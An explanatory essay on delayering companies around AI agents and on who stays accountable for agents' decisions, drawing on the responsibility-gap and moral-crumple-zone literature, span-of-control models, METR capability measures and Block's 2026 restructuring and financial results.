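# Redesigning companies around AI agents, and who stays accountable for what the agents decide

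## What middle managers and support staff do, and what accountability means

In most large companies, several levels of managers stand between the executives who set a goal and the employees who carry it out. These middle managers coordinate the work. They gather information and pass it on, assign tasks, track progress, settle priorities and approve spending. Large companies also have support departments such as finance, legal, human resources and procurement, which buys the company's goods and services. Companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that plan steps, use tools and act towards a goal with limited human input.

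Some companies are also delayering, or removing levels of management between the top and the front line. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents are flattening corporate hierarchies*, reports a survey of 15,000 professionals by the consultancy Korn Ferry, in which about 41% said their companies had cut management layers the year before. That figure includes cuts made for any reason, and the deepest changes are still concentrated in technology-minded companies. Those changes raise the question of who is responsible, because the managers who used to pass on information also answered for the decisions.

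### One decision, before agents

Suppose a kitchen appliance maker needs a new supplier of electric motors. A buyer in procurement asks three manufacturers for quotes. An engineer tests sample motors, a credit analyst in finance reads the manufacturers' accounts to judge whether they will stay in business, and a lawyer reviews the draft contract. The buyer puts all of this into a four-page memo with a recommendation. The procurement manager reads it, asks why the cheapest bidder has changed its auditor twice, gets an answer and signs. Because the contract exceeds the manager's spending limit, the file also goes to the operations director, who reads half a page and signs.

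Everyone in this chain did two jobs, which companies seldom had reason to separate because one salary paid for both. They condensed information, reducing three quotes, a test report and several sets of accounts to half a page, and they put their names to judgements. The initials and signature identified the analyst who had found the supplier sound and the manager who had thought the risk worth taking. If the motors failed in March, the director would know whom to ask, and that person would need to have reasons.

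Managers' job of handling information is much easier to see than their job of signing off. Goldman says a significant part of managers' work has traditionally been gathering information, communicating updates, scheduling meetings, tracking progress and keeping teams aligned. Andy Williamson, who runs a training company, told her that a mid-level manager can spend about a third of the week in meetings, mostly to keep people in sync. The payments company Block goes further and claims that hierarchy exists to route information. None of these descriptions mentions signing off.

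### Line, staff and span of control

Management writers divide a company's jobs into line and staff. People in line roles, such as the operations director and the plant managers, belong to the chain of command that makes and sells the product, and they can give orders down that chain. People in staff roles advise, serve or check the line. The lawyer and the credit analyst could object to the motor contract but could not order any motors. Some staff can also approve or veto decisions, usually within a limit, as the procurement manager could.

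Control functions, such as internal audit, compliance and financial control, check the rest of the company. Months after the motor purchase, an internal auditor might review the file as part of a sample and ask whether the manager had authority to sign and whether anybody really read the accounts. The check is useful because the auditor does not work for the people who made the decision.

Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, cut about 20% of its workforce in 2026 and wrote that most of those who left were "measurers". According to Goldman, he meant middle management, finance, legal, internal auditing and revenue recognition (deciding when a sale counts as income). The label obscures the difference between a manager who reports a number and an auditor who tests whether it is true.

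A manager's span of control is the number of people who report directly to them, and it largely determines how many managers a company needs. With a span of eight, 4,096 front-line employees need 512 supervisors, who need 64 managers, who need eight directors, who report to one chief executive. That makes 585 managers on four levels. With a span of 16, the same workforce needs 273 managers on three levels (256, 16 and one). If software does the tracking and relaying that limited a manager to eight people, the company can double the span and cut more than half of its management jobs, but it also loses the people in those jobs, who could have been asked to explain decisions.

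### AI agents and legal agents

According to an article in Solicitors Journal, an AI agent combines a language model's reasoning with conventional tools, such as database queries and transaction systems. It breaks a goal into smaller tasks and adjusts its approach as results come in. In the motor example, it could request the quotes, search the accounts, compare the contract with a template and write the half page. With access to the ordering system, it could also place the order. The information job would then be complete, perhaps within minutes, but no person would have judged the supplier to be sound.

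Lawyers use the word "agent" differently, so calling software an agent doesn't determine who is accountable for what it does. A legal agent is a person authorised to act for someone else, the principal, and can commit the principal to contracts within that authority. The procurement manager who signs for the motors is a legal agent of the company. A legal agent owes duties to the principal and can be sued for breaking them. An AI agent has no legal personality, so it cannot owe duties or pay damages.

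### Accountability, liability and cause

Suppose the motor manufacturer goes bankrupt in the spring. The credit analyst misread its accounts, mistaking a large loan for income, and the procurement manager signed the approval. A retail chain that ordered 10,000 mixers receives none of them.

The analyst bears causal responsibility because the analyst's mistake helped to cause the loss. The manager is accountable. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Here, the operations director can demand the manager's reasons and, if they are poor, take away the manager's authority to sign. If the director couldn't impose consequences, the manager would only be reporting. The company is liable, which means it has a legal duty, enforceable by a court, to pay or put things right. The retailer's contract is with the company, so the retailer can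 sue the company to recover its losses whatever the analyst did and however well the manager explains the decision.

One person can hold all three positions, as a sole trader does. In larger organisations, different people hold them. Solicitors Journal warns against conflating accountability with liability even in banking, where regulators are likely to look first to the board and senior management when an AI agent does harm. A regulator's conclusion about accountability may inform a court's view of who must pay, but need not determine it.

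If an AI agent replaces the analyst, the company still owes the retailer, but the cause is now the software. The manager's position becomes uncertain, particularly if the company removed the manager when it brought in the agent.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone could fairly fill that position. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which nobody could justly be held responsible. He reasons that responsibility requires control, which means a person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely and have suitable alternatives to choose from. An operator who follows an ordinary machine's manual has control because the manual sets out what the machine will do, and so accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer.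 For example, someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because no manual can list what a machine will have learned by next year. Matthias imagines an elevator system that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing her or him to miss a meeting at great cost. The building's operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will reach minimal waiting times overall, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. The error isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias concludes that neither party had enough control to deserve the blame, and he calls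 such cases the responsibility gap.

An AI agent can raise the same difficulty even if it does not learn on the job. Matthias points out that people cannot read what a neural network has stored and have to infer it from the network's behaviour. Nobody can therefore fully predict what an agent will do with a document unlike any in its tests.

He also considered having a human expert verify every result, but dismissed the idea in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The software was meant for places without an expert, and if an expert could check every result, nobody would need the software. This argument is weaker for office work, where checking a recommendation often takes much less time than preparing it. But every hour of careful checking still reduces the saving that justified using the agent.

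Matthias's argument also makes the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because it mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. Legislators can impose strict liability, a duty to pay that does not depend on fault, so a victim may receive compensation even where nobody deserves blame. Strict liability would not settle who has to explain the decision.

The main reply to Matthias is that someone chose to deploy the machine and can be held accountable for that choice. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, applies this reply to autonomous weapons. The argument for a responsibility gap depends on commanders having no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm, which he denies. A commander who could have left the weapon in its depot controlled whether it would do harm, even if the weapon picked the target. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility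 and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what the machine will do.

The reply works better for companies than for some of Matthias's own examples. He thought society could not do without learning machines, because no simpler program could explore a planet or run the elevators in a ninety-floor tower. But a company that gives supplier approval to an AI agent could have left it with the people who were already doing it.

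Wood's "everything" still places a lot of accountability on one decision. The executive who approved the agent can explain why the company trusted it with contracts up to a certain value, how the company tested it and who was supposed to notice errors. But the executive probably cannot explain why the agent chose one motor manufacturer over another for a particular order, whereas the procurement manager could have. The choice to deploy therefore gives the company somebody to question about the policy, but the retailer with no mixers may want to know why the agent chose that manufacturer.

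### The moral crumple zone

After a disaster, people usually find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines where the blame goes when people and machines share control. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the person absorbs the blame and the technology's reputation is protected.

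The idea grew out of a history of autopilot lawsuits. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) found that American courts and regulators kept responsibility with pilots and airlines even as automation took over more of the flying. They call the human operator a "liability sponge". A federal rule makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft. In *Klein v. United States*, a small plane crashed in a jet's turbulent wake, and the court blamed the pilot, partly for not switching on the autopilot. In *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta*, the plaintiff argued that the crew had accidentally switched off the autopilot because the switch had no guard, but the manufacturer avoided liability because its manual warned of the danger. Plaintiffs have occasionally won against manufacturers, as in a case against Piper Aircraft, but they need evidence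 of the malfunction, which crashes usually destroy.

Elish's main aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computer stopped preventing manoeuvres that could stall the plane. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. The nose rose so far that the computer classed the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze.

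French investigators described a combination of equipment, training and crew failures. Elish found that American news reports led with the pilots and only later mentioned that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the tubes, though not yet on this plane. She traces part of the problem to certification. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which is three seconds in cruise. When the autopilot meets that standard, that leaves only the pilot to blame, even though people are bad at taking over suddenly after hours of watching.

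The courts took much longer and reached a different conclusion. In 2023 a French court cleared Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. It found errors of imprudence but "no indisputable link of causality" with the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeal court reversed this, holding the companies "solely and entirely responsible". According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the causal chain within which the pilots acted. Each company received the maximum fine, 225,000 euros, and Airbus said that it would appeal. Courts can evidently shift blame from human operators back to companies, although here it took 17 years.

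That fits Elish's account better than it might seem, since she was writing about public perceptions of blame, mostly American ones, and expected crumple zones to form soon after a well-publicised accident. This happened in her other main case, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The press blamed human error within two weeks, although the operators who misjudged the cooling water level had no direct gauge for it. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Few people blamed the technicians, who could not see that anything was wrong. The accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

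A person in a crumple zone may also be at fault. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its backup driver was reportedly streaming a television show. The car's system had also identified the need for emergency braking, but Uber had set it up not to brake by itself or alert the driver, according to KQED's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*.

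When one remaining manager signs several hundred approvals a week, all prepared by an AI agent, that manager is in much the same position as the backup driver. The company can show a signature on every file, but the manager may have read very few of them. This leaves open who is accountable for decisions once AI agents take over the job of moving information.

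## Deciding which coordination work agents can take over

Before a company hands over coordination work, it needs to know what takes up its managers' time and how much of that an agent could do. Economists have modeled this, and many recent models of AI build on one that Luis Garicano published in 2000. He treated a hierarchy as a way to save on knowledge. Front-line workers solve the problems they can and pass the others up to someone who knows more. The company could instead hire people who can handle everything, but it would pay all of them for knowledge they would seldom use.

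### Garicano's knowledge hierarchy

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) restates the model with two levels. A worker can solve a share *x* of the problems that arrive and takes the rest to an expert. Each consultation uses *t* of the expert's time, where 1 is the time a worker needs to handle one problem. Each worker therefore uses (1 − *x*) × *t* of an expert's time, so the span of control, the number of workers one expert can support, is 1 ÷ ((1 − *x*) × *t*).

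If workers solve three quarters of their problems alone and a consultation takes half as long as handling a problem, each worker uses an eighth of an expert's time, so an expert's span is eight workers. To raise the span to 16, the company has to halve either the number of questions or the time each one takes. An AI agent might reduce the number by answering a buyer's question about spending limits, or reduce the time by giving the procurement manager a summary that makes the question quicker to answer.

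The company also chooses *x* when it hires. Pay in the model rises with the square of a worker's knowledge, so the company weighs the cost of better-qualified staff against the cost of experts. When consultations take less time, the company does better to hire people who know less and ask more, and their extra questions use up some of the time saved.

### What the span calculation leaves out

In the earlier example of 4,096 front-line employees, doubling the span from 8 to 16 cut the number of managers from 585 to 273. The staff divide evenly into teams at every level because 4,096 is both 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 × 16. Of the 312 management jobs that disappear, 256 belong to first-line supervisors, the managers closest to the work.

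The calculation assumes that supervisors can manage the wider span. A supervisor with eight reports and a 40-hour week has five hours for each of them. With 16 reports, that falls to two and a half hours, so agents would have to take over half of the supervisor's work for each person. Andy Williamson estimates that a mid-level manager can spend a third of the week in meetings. If agents took over only those meetings, the span would rise to 12, and the company would need 375 managers, still on four levels.

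The calculation also leaves out the cost of the agents and of checking their work, as well as the number of problems managers have to solve. The 256 supervisors were solving problems, and any that the agents can't solve go to the remaining supervisors, who now have twice as many people to look after. The calculation gives every supervisor the same span, though one may run a team of packers and another a team of engineers. The totals of 585 and 273 also don't show who could approve or explain a purchase.

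### Errors, checking and hiring

Xu and colleagues add AI that makes mistakes to Garicano's model of hierarchy. They assume that the AI's wrong answers look right, so only someone who knows the subject can spot them, and that the company has a person check all of the AI's work. They find that spans of control first narrow and later widen as AI improves.

In one version of the model, AI does part of the front-line work and the remaining staff check it. Using the values from one of the paper's illustrations and an error rate of 10%, a company that starts with 1,000 front-line staff needs 297 experts, a span of 3.37 staff per expert. When AI does 40% of the tasks, the company needs 792 staff and 244 experts, and the span falls to 3.25. When AI does 80%, it needs 584 staff and 100 experts, and the span rises to 5.84. The remaining staff must also know much more, because the model requires checkers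 to know at least as much as the AI they check. Front-line staff can solve 41% of problems alone before AI takes over any tasks, and 80% when it does 80% of them.

In the other versions, AI assists front-line staff, answers their questions in place of an expert, or helps experts answer faster. The company reacts by hiring less knowledgeable staff, who need more help, so the experts can become busier before AI saves them any time.

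Checking errors is therefore only part of the reason the span narrows at first. In the version where AI helps experts answer, the formulas can produce this narrowing without any errors. If a consultation takes 0.8 of the time needed to handle a problem, the span falls from about 3.6 to 3.3 when AI makes consultations a quarter shorter, then rises to about 6 when they are three quarters shorter. But if a consultation initially takes only 0.5 of that time, the span widens from the start, so the narrowing is less general than the paper's summary suggests.

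Xu and colleagues warn that companies may create bottlenecks in quality control and exception handling if they remove levels of management because they expect AI to improve. The experts in their model represent middle managers, although the model has only two levels. Xu and colleagues expect the model to fit best where answers are clearly right or wrong and mistakes are expensive, as in software, legal services and financial analysis.

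### A floor under the manager's time

Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, starts from the share of a manager's time that each direct report uses. If that share is *c*, the span can't exceed 1 ÷ *c*. AI shrinks the routine part of *c* but leaves a floor, *f*:

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) ÷ (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the share before AI, *K* is the amount of AI the company has and *γ* is how effectively AI reduces routine work. As *K* grows, the second term approaches zero and the span approaches 1 ÷ *f*. The floor represents consequential decisions for which people can't easily test the alternatives first. In Farach's newsroom example, AI writes the routine items, but the editor still decides whether to publish a disputed story.

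The supervisor with eight reports has a *c*₀ of 0.125, or five hours a week for each person. Farach illustrates the limits with floors of 0.06 and 0.12. A floor of 0.06, or 2.4 hours, limits the span to 16.7, and the supervisor would reach 16 reports only after AI had removed about 96% of the routine work. A floor of 0.12, or 4.8 hours, limits the span to 8.3, so no improvement in AI would let this supervisor take on a ninth person.

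Farach assumed these floors rather than measuring them, and he leaves open whether they come from uncertainty, differences in judgement or accountability. He suggests testing whether managers still spend as much time per subordinate reviewing such decisions after the routine work has gone. Only duties that grow with the team, such as approving each buyer's contracts, can limit the span in this way. A quarterly budget that takes two days for a team of any size would not limit it.

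### A price on every task

Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, argue that a company should move a task from a person to AI if, and only if, the AI's total cost is lower. The total is the direct cost plus a charge for risk. For a person, the risk includes mistakes, absence and resignation. For AI, it includes unreliable work, breaches of regulation and damage to the company's reputation. The direct cost of AI includes a share of its training cost, and that share falls as the number of users grows.

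Suppose a credit review costs $400 with an analyst and $10 with an agent. Of the suppliers the analyst approves, one in 200 later fails, compared with one in 100 for the agent. If each failure costs $60,000, the average cost of a review and any later failure is $700 per approved supplier for the analyst and $610 for the agent, so the agent should do the reviews. At $100,000 per failure, the averages are $900 and $1,010, so the analyst should keep them. The agent costs less overall only when a failure costs less than $78,000.

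In this model, the whole task goes to the cheapest candidate unless there is a tie or an outside requirement, such as a minimum human share. Such a requirement can therefore add human review even where AI alone would be cheaper.

Banerjee and colleagues also derive flatter companies, but they assume much of that result. Suppose four levels of management are cheapest when people do all the work. Their main assumption is that, with AI, a company with more than four levels could always remove one without raising its costs, which almost immediately implies that it never needs more than four. To get down to three, they have to assume that removing the fourth level strictly lowers the company's costs. They acknowledge that neither assumption follows merely from AI being cheaper than people. If the company moves to three levels and keeps 4,096 front-line positions, its average span of control has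 to rise from 8 to 16.

Replacing people saves more towards the top of a company, where salaries are higher, but accountability and regulation also make replacement harder there. Middle managers are the most exposed only under the further assumption that these two effects balance in a particular way. The model does not cover how a company divides decision rights and accountability between people and AI.

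### Why the models disagree

In Farach's model, managers' spans of control widen from the start, while in Xu and colleagues' model they can narrow first. The results differ because Farach's workers keep the skills they have, so easier coordination can only increase the number a manager can handle. In Xu and colleagues' model, the company changes whom it employs as soon as AI changes what knowledge is worth. A company that keeps its experienced buyers is closer to Farach's case. One that replaces them with cheaper recruits should expect its managers to be busier for a while.

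The models also differ on how flat a company can become. In Xu and colleagues' model, if AI does front-line work and is capable and reliable enough, the experts disappear, leaving one level of staff who know everything. This cannot happen in Farach's model if the floor is above zero. In Garicano's hierarchy, people go to a manager only because the manager knows more, so staff who know everything need no manager. But in the motor purchase, the buyer needed the procurement manager's signature no matter how much the buyer knew, because the company wanted a second person to answer for the contract. This suggests there is some kind of floor, though nobody has shown how high it is.

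These three models were not estimated from company data. Xu and colleagues point to research in which early-career employment fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI after 2022, while senior employment held steady or rose. This fits an early narrowing of spans, but it would also fit companies that had stopped recruiting. Farach cites studies in which companies that adopted AI became flatter, and says they don't establish that a floor exists.

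### How long a task agents can finish

All three models take the ability of AI as given. The best-known measure of that ability is the time horizon, published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. In a January note on the limits of this measure, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an error range from under 2 hours to more than 20. Newer models can probably manage longer tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the length of task leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, and METR's November update found some abilities still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,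 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Many coordination tasks take a person less than five hours, but that doesn't show that agents are ready for them. METR warned in the same note that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some tasks where mistakes matter and are hard to detect need a success rate of 98% or more. Even at 98%, an agent that handles 500 approvals a week gets ten wrong. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon, so its tests can't yet supply the figure most relevant to approvals.

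Coordination also differs from the tasks METR tested, which were self-contained and involved no back-and-forth with a person. An agent tracking a project may have to get an honest answer from an engineer who is behind schedule, and a program can't easily score whether it did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that most jobs involve other people and success that an algorithm can't score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

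The November tests included some work of this kind. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so models' judgement is improving too.

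Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons on real work with estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. This is one commentator's calculation, and it covers research and engineering, not management.

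A benchmark that Farach describes is closer to a manager's problem. Pan and colleagues tested models on points in software and research projects where work could go in different directions. The models averaged 62.3% accuracy when the deciding evidence was already available, and 21.0% when it would emerge only after substantial further work. Choosing a motor supplier is more like the second case, because the company learns whether the supplier is sound only after signing the contract.

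### A sorting test for tasks

A company can sort its coordination work by asking four questions about each task.

**Can someone check the result?** The check has to be possible before the harm occurs, and the checker has to know enough to notice a mistake. Anyone in procurement can see whether an agent collected three quotes, but only someone who can read accounts can confirm that it read a manufacturer's accounts correctly. This is why Xu and colleagues' company needs better-qualified staff to check the work.

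**Can the company undo the decision?** Farach notes that when an option costs little to try, a company can let an agent try several and keep the best. A company can sometimes make a decision reversible, for example by letting the agent place a trial order for 200 motors and leaving the annual contract to a person.

**Whom does an error harm?** A badly timed meeting annoys the people who attend. If an agent chooses a bad supplier, a retailer that had no say in using the agent can be left without mixers. Banerjee and colleagues' risk charge includes such harm only to the extent that it costs the company something, so a company that relies on cost alone will undercount losses to others.

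**Does someone need to be able to ask a person why?** An employee passed over for promotion may want reasons from someone who can reconsider the decision, and an auditor may want them from whoever approved a payment. Making the agent more accurate does not remove this need. In such cases, the company needs a person who knows the case well enough to explain the decision, even if an agent did all the preparation.

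| Task | Can someone check it? | Can the company undo it? | Whom does an error harm? | Must a person explain it? | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing late quotes | Yes, at once | Yes | Almost nobody | No | Agent |
| Summarising a supplier's accounts | Yes, with some expertise | Yes, until someone relies on it | The company | Only if a decision rests on it | Agent, with expert checks |
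| Reordering from an approved supplier | Yes | Usually, before delivery | The company | Seldom | Agent, up to a spending limit |
| Paying a supplier's new bank account | Yes, by calling the supplier | Often not | The company and the supplier | Yes | Agent prepares, person releases |
| Choosing a motor supplier | Only partly, before signing | At high cost | The company and its customers | Yes | Person, with an agent's preparation |
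| Deciding whom to promote | Hardly | Seldom | The employees | Yes | Person |

The answers to the four questions can change when small tasks add up. Each reorder of motors may be easy to check and cancel, but after 200 of them the company may depend on one manufacturer without anyone having decided that it should. The company needs to ask the questions about the whole series of orders as well as about each one.

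## Rebuilding the management layers

Agents can take over some of a manager's tasks, such as chasing late quotes and placing routine reorders, but somebody still has to decide which project gets the engineers, train new buyers and answer for the motor contract. The company can leave these duties with fewer managers, pass them to the employees below or let them lapse. Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, has cut about 40% of its staff and published a plan for working without permanent middle managers, so outsiders can see where it put each duty.

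### Block's cuts

In February 2026, Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, told shareholders that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that a much smaller team could do more, and do it better, with the AI tools Block was building. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block would concentrate on four things, including an "intelligence model" to coordinate the company itself.

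Block had reasons besides AI to shrink. It had 13,000 employees in late 2023, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, and Dorsey admitted then that the company had grown much faster than its business. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. Block might have cut some of the 4,000 jobs it eliminated in 2026 even without AI.

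### A company coordinated by software

Dorsey explained the new organisation in March 2026 in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia. The essay starts with the Roman army, in which eight soldiers shared a tent under one leader, ten of these squads made a century under a centurion, and six centuries made a cohort. Dorsey and Botha conclude that one leader can manage between three and eight people, although the centurion in their example had ten squads. A growing organisation therefore has to add levels, and each level slows information down.

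In their account, every level of the Roman army had a named commander with defined authority, who collected information from below and relayed decisions from above. They argue that AI can now do both, so companies no longer need the levels. They say much less about what happens to the commander's authority.

The relaying passes to what they call a company world model, a continuously updated picture of what employees are building, what is holding them up, where resources are going and what is working. Block can build one because its employees mostly work remotely and leave a record of nearly everything, including discussions, plans, code and decisions. If the kitchen appliance maker had such a model, it would contain the three quotes, the test report and the credit analyst's notes. The operations director could ask it why the cheapest bidder had changed its auditor twice, but it could answer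 only if someone had recorded the reason.

A second world model uses transactions to describe Block's customers. Dorsey and Botha consider this information unusually reliable because it records what people actually spend and repay, while people lie in surveys. That argument does not apply to the company model, which depends on what employees write about their own work. An engineer who is behind schedule can leave the delay out of an update, and may be more likely to do so once software reads every message.

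The intelligence layer is software that uses these models to combine Block's basic services, such as payments, lending and payroll, into an offer for one customer at a particular moment. Square, Cash App and Block's other products deliver the offer. If the software cannot put together an offer because Block lacks the necessary service, the company uses that failure to decide what to build next, a decision that a product manager would make in most companies.

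Parts of this exist. In June 2026, AI agents helped write and review nearly all changes to Block's production code, according to the company's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). In July, Block launched Buzz, a system for agents to collaborate, exchange messages and store code, partly to reduce the effort of coordination. But according to the same letter, Block is still building the wider intelligence layer. Code is also an easier place to start than supplier contracts, because programmers can test a change before they release it.

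### Where each of the manager's duties went

Block's design has three roles. Individual contributors are specialists who build and run one part of the system and make decisions about it without waiting for instructions. A directly responsible individual (DRI), a title best known from Apple, owns a problem that involves several teams. In Dorsey and Botha's example, a DRI spends 90 days working on why a particular group of merchants is leaving Square, with full authority to draw on the lending, interface and world model teams. Player-coaches, who replace traditional managers, still write code or design products and also develop the people around them.

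| What a manager did | Who or what does it in Block's design |
|---|---|
| Passing information up and down | The company world model |
| Tracking progress and noticing delays | The company world model |
| Assigning work | Individual contributors within their own specialism, and DRIs across teams |
| Settling priorities | DRIs |
| Deciding what to build next | The intelligence layer, through the offers it cannot put together |
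| Training people and maintaining standards | Player-coaches |
| Making ethical, unfamiliar or very high-stakes decisions | People, with no role specified |
| Approving contracts and spending | Not assigned |
| Settling disputes between two DRIs | Not assigned |
| Explaining a decision afterwards | Not assigned, though a DRI owns the outcome of a problem |

The first half of the table is mostly about information, and the design covers it well, but there are gaps towards the bottom. If two DRIs both have full authority to take the lending team's best engineer next week, someone above them has to choose, which is a middle manager's job even if that person has a different title.

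The appliance maker could assign its motor purchase to a directly responsible individual (DRI) who owns the supply of parts for three months. This person could call on the engineer, the credit analyst and the lawyer, and could find everything the procurement manager used to read, probably faster. But the company would still have to decide whether the DRI can sign a contract above the old manager's limit, and whether anyone else must sign it too.

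### Who explains a bad loan

Dorsey and Botha reserve decisions for people when they involve ethics, situations new to the model, or moments when "the cost of being wrong is existential". They do not explain who recognises such a moment. If software picks out the unusual cases, people will see only the ones it flags, but having people pick them out means they must read a lot of ordinary cases.

Most lending would fall outside these categories. In one of the essay's examples, a restaurant is running short of cash before a seasonal dip that the model has detected in earlier years. The intelligence layer assembles a short-term loan, adjusts the repayment schedule and offers the loan before the owner looks for one. Dorsey and Botha present it as an advantage that no product manager decided to build this.

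Suppose the dip is not seasonal. The office building next door has emptied, the lunch customers are not coming back, and the restaurant borrows and fails to repay. The mistake puts it out of business, but Block makes billions of dollars of loans every quarter and would hardly notice this one.

Several people at Block could each explain part of what happened. The lending specialists could show that the loan met their compliance and performance targets. The specialists who maintain the customer model could show that its forecast was reasonable given earlier years, and those who run the intelligence layer could show that it combined the forecast and the loan as intended. A DRI may have been responsible for keeping restaurants on Square, but a DRI with a 90-day assignment has probably moved on if the restaurant stops paying in the seventh month. Dorsey and Botha do not say who has to combine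 these explanations and answer for the loan. On Himmelreich's argument, that person would be whoever let the software make such offers, perhaps Dorsey, though he cannot know about each individual restaurant.

Block has used machine learning to assess loans, detect fraud and sign up merchants for over fifteen years, since long before the redesign, and calls risk and lending its "first intelligence layer". In its second-quarter letter, Block reports a loss rate below 4% on its groups of loans to merchants in every economic cycle it has been through. That figure may satisfy an investor, but a restaurant owner can't learn from it why Block offered this loan. The software now also designs the offer. Previously, a manager would have decided to offer such loans to restaurants and set the terms, and could have defended those choices.

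### Block's results

Block has reported strong results since the cut. Gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), which takes its figures from Block's shareholder letter. Adjusted operating income, which excludes restructuring and legal charges, rose 92% to $923 million. Such results two quarters after the cut would be unlikely if it had badly damaged the company.

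However, the growth began before the redesign. The table draws on Block's earlier letters and its third-quarter results, including the lending figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quarter | Gross profit | Growth over a year | New consumer loans | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $2.29 billion | 9% | $9.7 billion | 32% |
| Q2 2025 | $2.54 billion | 14% | $11.9 billion | 40% |
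| Q3 2025 | $2.66 billion | 18% | $13.6 billion | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.87 billion | 24% | $18.5 billion | 69% |
| Q1 2026 (cut announced) | $2.91 billion | 27% | $17.6 billion | 82% |
| Q2 2026 | $3.17 billion | 25% | $18.9 billion | 59% |
| Q3 2026 | $3.24 billion | 22% | $19 billion | 40% |

Growth in gross profit sped up throughout 2025 and has slowed slightly in both full quarters since the cut. The redesign cannot be credited with the earlier rise, which was already under way. The slowdown does not show that the redesign did harm either, because high growth is harder to sustain as a company gets larger.

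Much of the rise also came from lending. In the second quarter, the part of Block's business that includes lending contributed $387 million of the $629 million increase in gross profit. 24/7 Wall St. attributes the third-quarter jump in adjusted operating income almost entirely to Cash App's loans. A lender can increase its income quickly by lending more, and Block does not deduct loan losses from gross profit.

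Those losses are growing faster than the lending. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, report that losses on transactions, loans and consumer receivables (money customers owe) rose 65.6% to $601.7 million. The increase, about $238 million, equals about two fifths of the increase in gross profit. Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, told them that repayment rates on Cash App's short-term loans remained strong.

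Lower pay costs explain another part of the profit. Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. If Block was already saving that much by the third quarter, the savings account for about half of the $443 million increase in adjusted operating income. Block saves the salaries of 4,000 people whether or not its new way of coordinating works. However, it had recorded $495 million in restructuring charges by the end of September.

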